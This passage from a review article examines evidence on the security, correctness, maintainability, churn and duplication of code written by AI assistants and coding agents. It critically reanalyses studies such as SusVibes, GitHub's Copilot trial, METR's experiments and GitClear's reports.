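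Veracode contrasts the 56% with the fact that nearly all the code compiles. Compiling is a much lower standard than working, so this comparison doesn't show whether security has kept pace with correctness. SusVibes provides better evidence because it tests the same code for both.

### Asking for secure code

The 400-application experiment tested whether asking for security changes the code that agents write. Darko Andročec wrote 100 specifications for web applications, ranging from single-purpose utilities to platforms with several kinds of user. Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of specific security requirements, such as salted password hashing and defences against SQL injection and request forgery. Scanners then examined each application's source code, its libraries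 and the running program.

The paragraph reduced the average number of findings per application from 20.1 to 13.5, with similar results for both agents. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. But the agents also installed an average of 6.4 libraries per application instead of 3.1, and serious warnings about known flaws in libraries rose from 198 to 344.

Many of the new libraries were unnecessary. Andročec looked at Node.js applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts. With the security paragraph, 95% of them included a login or session library, compared with 45% without it. The agents apparently treated the list of protections as features to build.

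The number of serious warnings varied widely with the choice of library. Of the Node.js applications that received the paragraph and needed certain password, session or database functions, 67 used at least one library that brings in extra build software, and averaged 5.1 serious warnings each. The 12 that used only alternatives without that software had none. Andročec suggests naming the safer libraries in the prompt, though 12 applications is a small sample and the agents, not the experimenter, chose the libraries.

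Security hints helped much less on SusVibes. Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt already included a general reminder about security. When they also told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the share was 14.5%, and the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

Andročec's explanation is that an agent starting a new application must choose defaults, such as cookie settings and the security headers sent with each page, and the paragraph changes those choices. In an existing project, someone has already made those choices, and the remaining flaws are in the logic. This seems plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. Scanners are good at spotting a missing header, while the SusVibes tests check for one specific flaw that a person had to discover.

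### What gets into published code

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues examined snippets on GitHub that developers had generated with Copilot and two similar tools. They found security weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. Mousavi and colleagues report that these weaknesses belonged to 43 CWE types, eight of which are on the list of the 25 most dangerous.

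A later scan found a much lower rate of vulnerabilities. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran CodeQL on public files credited to AI tools and found no recognised vulnerability in 87.9% of them. The sample contained 7,703 files, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). About 92% of them came from ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about completion tools or agents.

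The fall from about 30% to 12% probably comes from the choice of tools, code and scanning rules, so it doesn't show that AI code became safer. Whole files are usually longer than snippets and have more room for flaws, so all else being equal, the later figure should be higher. CodeQL is also the scanner that missed every vulnerability in Asare and colleagues' trial samples.

Scans of agents' work find a similar mixture. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* reports security issues in 5,142 AI-attributed commits from 1,643 repositories. These issues made up 4.7% of all those found in the scan and include risky practices that nobody could exploit yet. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examines 438 pull requests meant to tidy code without changing what it does. Projects merged 322 of them, and at least 27 of the merged ones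 introduced new security findings, mostly risky practices rather than severe vulnerabilities.

None of these figures comes with a comparable figure for human-written code. Two other studies compare agents with people, but their results conflict. In Baumann and colleagues' study, vibe-coded commits had 0.47 security findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 in human-only commits. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that 0.9% of agents' pull requests contained a password or key written into the code, compared with 2.2% of human ones. Agents also less often ran text as code in an unsafe way (0.2% against 0.8%). Agents may avoid these well-known mistakes but make others more often. The choice of projects may also explain the difference.

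The unit of measurement affects how alarming a result sounds. The group with the worst rate in the study had 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, which means roughly 5% of 100-line files would contain a finding.

### What scanners miss and wrongly report

Nearly all the scans of published code use static analysis. To find SQL injection, a typical scanner traces values that an outsider controls, such as the name typed into a form, through the program and reports a flaw if one can reach a database command without a step that makes it safe. In the `find_user` example, it would report CWE-89 because the name is joined directly into the command.

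The same rule can raise a false alarm. If the rest of the program only calls `find_user` with names from a fixed list, an attacker can't exploit it, but a scanner that checks the function by itself will still report it. Other false alarms come from the way researchers run the tools. Andročec marked 832 of 7,553 findings as likely false because of how the test environment was set up, and didn't confirm that any of the rest were exploitable. Almukhtar and colleagues excluded test files from their security scan because the scanner reports a command that is common and harmless in tests.

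Missed flaws are harder to count. Scanners do worst when safety depends on what a particular program is meant to do. Haynes describes a flaw in Vyper, a compiler for programs that run on blockchains. When the compiler copies a list, it has to copy the contents before it records the new length. If it records the length first, the program can write outside the list's memory. Each line is correct on its own and every functional test passes, so a general-purpose rule has nothing to match. The flaw that an engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study noticed, a profile page that let anyone edit anyone else's details, is similar because a scanner can't tell who should be allowed to edit a profile.

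Coverage also varies between languages. In Andročec's experiment, static analysis found an average of 7.3 problems in each Node.js application, 7.0 in each Python one and 0.6 in each PHP one. PHP wasn't safer, because scans of the running applications found almost the same number in all three languages, between 10.7 and 10.9. The main PHP scanner produced only four findings across 60 applications, and no tool checked the PHP libraries.

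These errors make the absolute percentages unreliable. They distort comparisons less when the same scanner checks both groups, since it will usually make the same mistakes in each.

### Whether acceptance filters out flaws

Suppose a tool offers 1,000 suggestions, 400 of them vulnerable, and developers accept 300. Here are three ways this could turn out:

| Developers' choices | Vulnerable among 300 accepted | Vulnerable among 700 rejected |
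|---|---|---|
| They avoid most of the flaws | 30 (10%) | 370 (53%) |
| They don't notice the flaws | 120 (40%) | 280 (40%) |
| They prefer the vulnerable code, perhaps because it is shorter | 180 (60%) | 220 (31%) |

A test of the tool's output gives 40% in all three cases, so it can't show how much of the accepted code is vulnerable. A scan of published code can't show how much of the original output was vulnerable. If the scan finds that 10% of accepted code is vulnerable, the output may have been 40% vulnerable before developers filtered it, as in the first row, or it may have been 10% vulnerable and developers filtered nothing.

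The two kinds of measurement can be combined, but only if they cover the same suggestions. Let r be the vulnerable share of everything the tool offers, a the vulnerable share of what developers accept, b the vulnerable share of what they reject, and p the acceptance rate. Then:

r = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so b = (r − p × a) / (1 − p)

The gap between Pearce and colleagues' 40% and Fu and colleagues' 30% may reflect only a difference in tasks, because Pearce and colleagues chose risky tasks while Fu and colleagues collected whatever people had published. If the tasks were comparable, the figures could be used for r and a. With an acceptance rate of 30%, b would then be 44%, which would make developers modestly good at rejecting vulnerable code.

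Functional tests alone are a poor filter for vulnerable code. A project that merged every Fable 5.1 solution that passed the functional tests in Endor Labs' benchmark would accept 156 changes, 89 of them vulnerable. Haynes estimates that having engineers read all 156, at half an hour each, would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 to generate them.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, measured both accepted and rejected code. They identified 675 pull requests in which agents worked on security, such as fixing a vulnerability. For each one, they ran the scanner Semgrep on the project before and after the change and counted only new findings. Adding up their figures for the five agents gives:

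| Outcome | Pull requests | With at least one new finding |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

The merged code was about as likely to have a finding as the rejected code. Allowing for chance, the true rate in merged requests could be anywhere from about 5 percentage points lower than in rejected ones to 7 points higher, so these reviewers may have filtered out slightly more of the code with findings, but a large effect is unlikely. Even if the projects rejected every open request, the share of rejected requests with a finding would rise only to 16.5%.

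Changes described as security work are a demanding test because people would be expected to review them closely. Reviewers may still have caught the worst cases, since the request with the most findings, 109, was rejected by its project. Semgrep also can't show whether reviewers caught the kinds of flaw that scanners miss. In a separate analysis, the strongest predictors of a merge included the project's overall merge rate and its merge rate for the same requester's earlier work. Rabbi and colleagues found that many rejections came from inactivity or missing tests.

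Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, reached a similar result for 4,762 agent pull requests that projects merged or closed without discussion. The researchers merged the rejected requests into a private copy of each project to measure the effect they would have had. They found that 98.5% of all the requests left the number of security findings unchanged, and that the effect on security didn't distinguish accepted requests from rejected ones. Only about 70 requests changed the number of findings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate tendency to reject less secure code. It also counted net changes, so a request that fixed one flaw and added another counted as neutral.

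Among Codex's requests, which made up most of that study's sample, 46.6% of the rejected ones increased the number of general code-quality warnings, compared with 29.8% of the accepted ones. Hasan and colleagues consider this pattern too inconsistent across agents to explain the decisions. Still, the pattern suggests that a project can reject untidy code while accepting insecure code.

Both studies concern merges, where reviewers have the most information. Developers have much less time and context when they accept a completion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) compared accepted and rejected completions using data from an industry partner. Accepted completions were more common among developers and projects that had accepted more in the past, after shorter stretches of existing code, and in older versions of the editor. None of these features measures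 whether the suggestion was secure.

Baumann and colleagues found that in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, users kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% when users and the agent shared the writing. The sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything also produced less secure commits. Users may have kept more of the agent's code in those sessions because they checked it less or because the work was different. The researchers scanned only committed code, but their logs also include the agent-written code that users discarded. Scanning that code would show how its security compares with that of the committed code.

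## Experiments on correctness and ease of maintenance

Developers may judge other kinds of quality better than they judge security, because they can find many functional faults by running the code and some maintenance problems by reading it. Several experiments have compared code written with and without an assistant, measuring either how correct it is or how easily someone can change it later. Most graded finished programs, which mix accepted suggestions with the developer's own code, so the results don't show whether developers accepted the better suggestions.

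### GitHub's trial of Copilot

GitHub, which sells Copilot, published a widely reported trial in November 2024, *Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?* Its customer research team recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to use Copilot or no AI. Each wrote part of a web server for a fictional restaurant-review site. The team received valid code from 202 people, 104 with Copilot and 98 without, and ran ten automated tests on each submission. Participants whose code passed all ten then reviewed other people's submissions without knowing who had used Copilot.

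Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests (p < 0.01). The original figure was 56%, as Visual Studio Magazine (2024) reported at the time, but GitHub later removed an invalid submission. The reviewers found much smaller differences:

| Measure | With Copilot, compared with no AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per "code error" | 18.2 against 16.0 | 0.002 |
| Readability rating | 3.62% higher | 0.003 |
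| Reliability rating | 2.94% higher | 0.01 |
| Maintainability rating | 2.47% higher | 0.041 |
| Conciseness rating | 4.16% higher | 0.002 |
| Reviewer would approve the code | 5% more likely | 0.014 |

The "code errors" in this table are things that make code harder to read, such as unclear names, long lines, missing documentation and repeated code. GitHub did not count faults that stop a program from working. The average submission, about 85 lines long, had 4.63 of these errors with Copilot and 5.35 without it, a difference of less than one per program.

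Dan Cîmpianu, a developer based in Romania, published a critique the following month. Computing's *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?* reports his argument that the task was simplistic and that Copilot's training data probably already covered it. This is a good reason not to apply the result to large or unusual projects. Neowin's *GitHub's claims under scrutiny over Copilot's questionable code quality metrics* reports two further objections, that the ratings were subjective and that the reviewers had taken part in the study. The second seems less serious, since the reviewers didn't know which code came from which group.

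Cîmpianu also objected that GitHub gave percentage improvements without the underlying rates, according to TechRadar's *Code written by OpenAI and praised by GitHub may not be as good as Github says*. A 53% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 61%. The p-value limits the possibilities, because with groups of this size a simple test gives p < 0.01 only if at least 34% of the developers without Copilot passed, compared with 52% of those with it. If GitHub's statistics are right, Copilot therefore raised the pass rate by at least about 18 percentage points, a large gain in correctness on this task.

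The review scores are weaker evidence. GitHub says that at least ten people reviewed each submission, but its 1,293 reviews could then cover at most 129 of the 202 submissions. The post doesn't explain how the team chose which submissions to review, or whether the analysis accounted for each program having many reviews. Treating those reviews as independent would make small differences look more certain than they are.

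An editor's note on the post explains the changes to the test results, but doesn't address the choice of task, the reviewers or the exclusion of bugs. GitHub had a commercial interest in a favourable result, so the missing details matter more.

Other trials found mixed effects on correctness. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises two such studies. In one, about 100 people at ANZ Bank solved algorithmic problems in Python, and their code had fewer bugs when they used Copilot. The other combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Its only measure of quality was how often the source code was successfully built into a runnable program. Builds succeeded less often with Copilot at Accenture, but there was no difference across the three companies combined.

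### Handing the code to a second developer

Borg and colleagues tested maintainability by asking people to change code. This is more direct than a reviewer's rating, which is a prediction of how easy other people will find the code to change.

In the first stage of the experiment, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second stage, new developers were each randomly assigned one of these solutions and added another feature without AI. If AI-assisted code is confusing or awkwardly structured, the developers who received it should take longer or leave the code in a worse state.

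A second change to code can expose problems that a reviewer of the first change might miss. The application already searched recipes by text. The first task added search by time, and the second added search by cost. Some developers in the second stage found a short, working condition that checked text and time, and added cost to it, which made it long and hard to read. This happened in 7 of 40 cases with AI-assisted code and 1 of 35 with code written without AI assistance.

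In total, 151 people completed the experiment in late 2024, and 95% of them were professional developers. Those who used AI in the first stage mostly chose Copilot, ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor. The second stage had 75 participants:

| Measure after the second change | AI-assisted code | Other code | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time taken | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 90 minutes less to 38 more |
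| CodeHealth, a maintainability score from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.03 lower to 0.12 higher |
| Median share of lines run by the tests | 70% | 70% | 1 point lower to 1 higher |
| How productive the second developer felt, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.40 lower to 0.10 higher |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The result for time is compatible with AI-assisted code taking anywhere from about half as long to about a fifth longer to extend. Some developers spent hours setting up the software or learning modern Java, and this variation could easily hide a moderate effect of the code itself.

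Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second stage but had 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 57% chance of detecting one of 0.5. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on maintainability in this setting, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The CodeHealth score averages about 50 files, many of which the developers had no reason to touch, so its narrow range is less reassuring.

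A separate analysis estimated the effect of AI use by people who strongly agreed that they used it habitually. Their code scored slightly higher on CodeHealth after the second change, by 0.10 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). The estimated probability that their code was also faster to extend was 76%, but this fell to about 38% when the researchers started from a pessimistic assumption about AI.

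Borg and colleagues randomly assigned developers in the second stage, which made those groups comparable, but not in the first stage, when the original code was written. Developers who preferred AI could use it in that stage, and they included more Java beginners. The researchers adjusted for Java skill and AI experience, though the groups may have differed in other ways. They also excluded code that failed the acceptance tests, so they compared only working solutions.

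Four of the AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, and one of them added 10,788, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The median AI-assisted solution was still shorter, at 123 added lines compared with 166 without AI. Borg and colleagues worry more about the volume of code than about the quality of individual files, but a single change to a small application can't show how such growth affects a project over several years.

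This study also had commercial connections. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates CodeHealth, and three other authors work for a consultancy that offers AI-assisted development. But the researchers published their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

### When coding agents write the code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) adapted the two-stage design to coding agents. They started with real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, each with tests to check the solution. They deleted the contents of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. If the rewritten code passed the project's existing tests, the agent then attempted the original request twice, once starting from the agent-written code and once from the human-written code.

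The researchers report that agents solved up to 13.1% fewer tasks when they built on agent code, but this figure comes from one model on one of four collections of tasks. Adding up the results for the 406 tasks on which they could compare all four models gives:

| Model | Solved, starting from human code | Solved, starting from agent code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | 6.2 points lower |
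| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | None |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | 9.6 points lower |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | 6.2 points lower |

The average drop was 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Newer models have since replaced the ones in the experiment.

Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design. A bug report describes a fault in the human code, and its tests were meant to check a fix to that code, so both may fit the human version better. The original code was public, so it may also have been in the models' training data. Patel and colleagues discarded any rewrite that already satisfied the original request, because it left the agent nothing to do. Some of those rewrites may have been better than the human code, since they no longer contained the bug.

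To explain the gap, Patel and colleagues examined cases where an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. Standard measures of complexity and length mostly didn't predict which version would be harder to build on. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted this better.

Suppose the human version of a function returns an empty list when a file is missing, while the agent's version stops with an error. If no test covers missing files, both versions pass. A later feature that relies on the empty list will work with the human version and fail with the agent's. A complexity score would not reveal the problem, and a reviewer who accepted the agent's version would have had little reason to notice it.

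*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares cleaner and messier code under controlled conditions and concludes that the clean-code principles that help human maintainers appear to help agents too. It leaves open whether the benefits build up over a project's life.

Maintenance also depends on whether anyone understands the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants, some using a coding agent, completed programming tasks, then answered questions about their code and extended it without an agent. Agent users produced more accurate code at first but understood it less well. Novices with agents matched the accuracy of experts with agents but understood their code less well.

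Agent users also did better on the extension task, apparently because more of them had working code to start from. They did worse after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first program, but that adjustment may exaggerate the harm. An agent can help a weak programmer reach an accuracy that only a stronger one would reach alone, so agent users may have been weaker programmers than the people without agents whose first programs were equally accurate.

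This is consistent with the results of Borg and colleagues, whose second-stage developers had never seen the code. A program can be easy for a new developer to extend even if the person who accepted it can't explain it.

### How much accepted code developers rewrite

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) examines acceptance more closely than the other experiments here. Researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

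The 13 developers whose usage data METR could collect accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. When developers rejected code, they sometimes tried another prompt and sometimes gave up on the AI. One developer spent at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it and writing the code by hand.

Accepted code usually needed more work. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up. Three quarters said they read every line of it. In screen recordings of 44 tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. One developer described accepting code and then doing "a lot of simplifying".

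These developers often accepted code as a useful draft. The acceptance rate counts a draft that needs a new variable name the same as one that needs major changes.

The clean-up seems to have worked, since Becker and colleagues judged that the pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI. After reviewers had commented, developers worked for another 15 minutes on average when AI was allowed and another 9 minutes when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. But all these developers knew their projects well and expected strict reviews. People with less experience or less demanding reviewers may leave more of the problems unfixed.

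In METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, some participants said their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in code quality or the amount of testing and documentation (METR, 2026). METR didn't measure these differences, so it is unclear whether AI made the work better or worse.

### What developers believed about their code

All the participants in Becker and colleagues' study said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, and the researchers found no reason to doubt this when they read the requests. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although developers estimated afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. In the later experiment, METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR expects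 that the true benefit was larger because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

In the first stage of Borg and colleagues' experiment, habitual AI users felt considerably more productive when they used AI. This is consistent with the recorded times, as the median was 30.7% shorter in the AI group as a whole. CodeHealth scores did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the second developers, who inherited the code, felt no more productive when it was AI-assisted.

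In surveys, other developers are more optimistic about quality. In GitHub's *Research* (2023), 85% of developers felt more confident in the quality of their code when they used Copilot and its chat feature. Because this figure counts the developers who felt some improvement and doesn't measure its size, it doesn't conflict with the small gains that reviewers found in the 2024 trial.

*Evolving with AI* (2026) found that 48.4% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their code, while 9.7% thought AI had made it worse. Half saw no change in readability. One participant reported being "more paranoid" about code written by AI, which suggests that some of the improvement could come from closer checking. In the study's usage logs, debugging declined over time among non-users but not among AI users. More debugging can mean either more faults or more care in finding them, so the logs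 don't show whether code quality improved.

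## Churn and duplication across whole codebases

The code-analytics company GitClear has tried to measure how whole projects change as accepted AI-generated code builds up, using records from many companies and open-source projects. Its reports show more churn and more copied code as AI assistants spread. These increases are probably real, but the reports are weak evidence of what caused them, even though people often cite them as proof that AI makes code worse.

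### Churn and the 7.1% projection

In January 2024, Harding and Kloster analysed 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. About two thirds of the data came from companies that agreed to share it, and the rest from open-source projects. Churn rose from 3.3% of changed lines in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023, and they projected 7.1% for 2024.

The evidence for the projection was weak. Harding and Kloster gave a GPT-4 model the churn figures for 2022 and 2023 and asked it to extend them by a year with a quadratic curve. A quadratic curve needs at least three points to fix its shape, and the model's answer included a warning that using two could lead to large errors. The result is almost exactly what a straight line would give. Churn had risen by 1.56 percentage points, from 3.97% to 5.53%, and adding another 1.56 gives 7.09%.

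GitClear's next report put churn in 2024 at 5.7%, as Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, note. It also lowered the figure for 2023 to 4.5%. A set of slides from October 2025, GitClear's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), revised 2022 as well:

| Year | January 2024 report | 2025 report | October 2025 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.0% | | 3.3% |
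| 2023 | 5.5% | 4.5% | |
| 2024 | 7.1% (projected) | 5.7% | |
| 2025 | | | 5.1% |

The dataset changed between reports, which may explain the revisions. Churn rose within each version, but figures from different versions can't be read as a trend. The drop from 5.7% in 2024 to 5.1% in 2025 could be a real improvement or a change of method. Larridin, another vendor, lists 7.1% as the churn rate for 2025, most likely copied from the old forecast.

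Harding and Kloster also reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and the use of Copilot, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It rests on four points:

| Year | Assumed share of developers using Copilot | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 0% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 10% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 30% | 5.5% |

Nobody measured how many developers in the dataset used Copilot. The 30% figure comes from a survey of other developers, which also covered ChatGPT, and the 10% figure is a guess based on GitHub's statement that Copilot had millions of users.

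Almost anything that grew steadily over those four years would also correlate with churn. The calendar year correlates with it at 0.92, and the number of repositories in GitClear's sample, which grew from 497 to 1,294, correlates at 0.94. The growing sample could explain part of the rise in churn, since the newer projects may have had higher churn from the start.

Churn rose by 9% in 2021 and by another 9% in 2022. Harding and Kloster saw a hint of Copilot's effect in the 2022 rise, even though they assumed that nobody used Copilot in 2021. The 39% rise in 2023 stands out, but one unusual year isn't enough to identify a cause.

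### Moved and copied lines

GitClear counts a line as moved when a developer cuts it from one place and pastes it unchanged into another file or function. Developers often do this to turn existing code into a shared component, so the company treats moved lines as a sign that developers are reusing code and copied lines as a sign that they are not.

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covered 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. Its main finding was that copied lines had overtaken moved lines for the first time. Moved lines fell from about 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2024, while copied lines rose from 8.3% to 12.3%, as recounted in *The copilot paradox* (Maric, 2026). The crossover came mostly from the fall in moved lines.

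Both figures are shares of all changed lines. If developers write much more new code and move as many lines as before, the moved share falls anyway. Harding and Kloster's first report includes the raw counts, so it is possible to divide them by the number of contributors:

| Lines per contributor | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changed lines | 1,815 | 2,084 | 2,228 | 2,463 |
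| Moved | 453 | 515 | 456 | 417 |
| Copied | 150 | 176 | 210 | 258 |
| Churned | 60 | 76 | 88 | 136 |

Moved lines fell by about a third as a share of changed lines between 2020 and 2023, but the average contributor moved only 8% fewer lines. Copying and churn per contributor rose by 72% and 126%, respectively.

The same problem affects the report's claim that developers changed code older than a month 24% less frequently in 2023 than in 2022. The 24% is the fall in that code's share of all revised lines. The average contributor revised about 24 lines of older code in each year, while the amount of very new code they revised rose from 62 lines to 89.

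The timing of the fall in moved lines is also hard to explain by AI alone. The share dropped from 24.8% to 20.5% during 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Harding and Kloster assumed that at most 10% of developers used Copilot in 2022. If those developers had stopped moving code entirely and everyone else had carried on as before, the share would still have been about 22.3%. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in which projects GitClear tracked or in the kind of work companies wanted.

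Moved lines are only a rough measure of reuse. GitClear records an added line when a developer calls an existing function instead of rewriting it, but it may record hundreds of moved lines when someone merely reorganises a project's files.

GitClear's July 2026 report covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. New commits contained 35% fewer calls to other functions, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). This is more direct evidence that developers are building on existing code less often. Moved code was also down 70%, and changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year were down 74% since 2023.

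The report also found that AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of the total. If those commits contained no moved lines and all other commits stayed the same, moved code would fall by only about 25%, so a 70% fall needs a further explanation. The AI-assisted commits may have been much larger than the others, or a lot of AI use may have gone unrecorded. Developers may also have moved less code when working by hand.

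### Why the duplication figures differ

GitClear's estimates of the rise in duplication range from under 50% to eightfold, because the company has counted several different things:

| Reported increase | What GitClear counted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| From 8.3% to 12.3% | Share of changed lines that appear in several files or functions in one commit | 2024 with 2021 |
| Eightfold | Blocks of five or more lines that duplicate nearby code | During 2024 |
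| 81% | Runs of five or more repeated lines, ignoring trivial ones | 2026 with a baseline before widespread AI use |
| 4.1 times | Copied lines per developer per week | Regular AI users with non-users in late 2025 |

LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) includes the eightfold figure, which comes from the same report as the 12.3%. The two can both be right because the 12.3% is the share of changed lines that are copied, while the eightfold figure refers to the number of copied blocks of five or more lines. Suppose developers change 1,000 lines and 100 of them are copies. The copied share is 10% whether the copies come in fifty runs of two lines or ten runs of ten lines, but there are no blocks of five or more lines in the first case and ten in the second.

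A shift from short repeats to long ones would therefore increase the number of blocks far more than the share of copied lines. Assistants that insert whole functions at a time would be expected to cause such a shift. The eightfold rise is less informative without the underlying rate, because something rare can become eight times as common and still be rare. GitClear advertises the same report with a third figure, "4x more code cloning".

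The eightfold and 81% figures are harder to reconcile, since both concern blocks of at least five lines. If the number of duplicated blocks rose eightfold in 2024 and was only 81% above a similar baseline in 2026, it must have fallen by more than three quarters in between. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, described no such fall to LeadDev and said only that duplication "didn't increase as much" as before. The company most likely changed its method or baseline.

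Some of the extra copying may also be harmless. GitClear's first report counted test code along with other code, and Harding and Kloster thought tests probably affected the amount of copying. Tests often repeat setup code on purpose so that each can run on its own. If AI leads developers to write more tests, copied lines will increase even if the main program is no more repetitive.

### Errors that the code hides

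The July 2026 report introduced a measure of error masking, which rose by 47% from its base year. GitClear counts constructions that stop a program from reporting unexpected inputs. This Python function contains one:

```python
def read_price(path):
    try:
        return float(open(path).read())
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the price file is missing, the function returns zero and the shop gives the item away. Without the `try` and `except` around the line that reads the price, the program would stop with an error and someone would notice the missing file. Testing the function with a valid file wouldn't reveal the difference.

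Harding's explanation is that working out which inputs a function might receive takes time and computing power, while code that never reports an error satisfies the request with less of both. However, the measure would also count code that isn't a mistake, because good programmers catch errors they expect, such as a lost network connection. To identify the mistakes, a careful reader has to judge whether the program can safely continue after each error.

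### Comparing heavy AI users with non-users

In its early reports, GitClear had to infer AI use from the date. It has since connected its software to Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so it can measure how much each developer uses them. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, compared 2,172 developer-weeks (one person's work in one week) at commercial companies between September and December 2025.

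| Per developer per week | Non-users | Regular AI users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 5.2 |
| Diff Delta (GitClear's score for lasting changes) | 221 | 938 | 4.2 |
| Diff Delta for test code only | 37 | 147 | 4.0 |
| Minutes of review by colleagues | 133 | 416 | 3.1 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 9.4 |

Harding puts the overall difference in output at 4.2 times. Dividing 9.4 by 4.2 shows that regular users churned about 2.2 times as many lines per unit of output. The unit of output is a score, not a number of lines, so this doesn't mean that their churn rate was 2.2 times as high. Measuring output by commits lowers the ratio to 1.8.

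The heaviest users, whom GitClear calls power users, churned about 19 times as many lines as non-users and had about 14 times their Diff Delta. Their churn per unit of Diff Delta was therefore only about 1.4 times that of non-users. If AI use directly increased churn per unit of output, these developers should have had the highest ratio. The group was too small for a firm conclusion, but its results don't fit a simple pattern in which more AI use means sloppier work.

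Harding names three other differences between the groups that could produce the same pattern. Senior engineers often adopt AI early, and they already write more code with less review. Startups also adopt it early, and their median developer produces 89% more lasting code than the median developer at a large company. Finally, developers may use AI most in weeks when they have few meetings and plenty to build.

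To reduce these problems, Harding compared regular users with themselves in the same week a year earlier. Their output had grown by about 25%. If non-users' output stayed constant, regular users were already producing about 3.4 times as much as non-users the year before (4.2 divided by 1.25). Most of the gap therefore reflects who uses AI heavily.

The 25% isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect either, because these developers had another year of experience by 2025 and may have used some AI in 2024. GitClear also chose the 2025 weeks for their high AI use, so those weeks may have been unusually busy, while the 2024 weeks were chosen only to match the dates.

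The 25% figure also concerns output, and the 9.4 figure comes from comparing different people. Startups and senior engineers build many prototypes and throw code away, with or without AI. Some of the churn gap, like most of the output gap, could have existed before these developers used AI heavily.

GitClear has a commercial interest in this research, and its first report ends by recommending the company's own tools for tracking the problems it describes. The company doesn't seem simply hostile to AI, since its cohort study reports more testing and proportionally less review time among heavy users. Its incentive is to make measurements such as churn seem important, whichever way the results point.

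### Causes of churn other than bad code

Harding and Kloster initially described churn as changes that were "either incomplete or erroneous" when the developer first submitted them. By 2026, Harding wrote that churn has many causes and is far from a pure signal of bad code. For example, a company may request a feature and then change its mind within the same week.

Some revision is planned. A developer may submit a simple version of a feature, get comments from colleagues and extend it the following week. Developers also write exploratory code to learn what is needed. *Between the Commits* (2026) finds that, in a project written entirely by Claude, developers never had to change most blocks of code again. Of the 400 blocks that changed once or twice, 270 changed during proactive work rather than in response to a problem. Three modules accounted for 79.2% of the churn, and they handled the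 project's most exploratory task, figuring out how an existing system worked.

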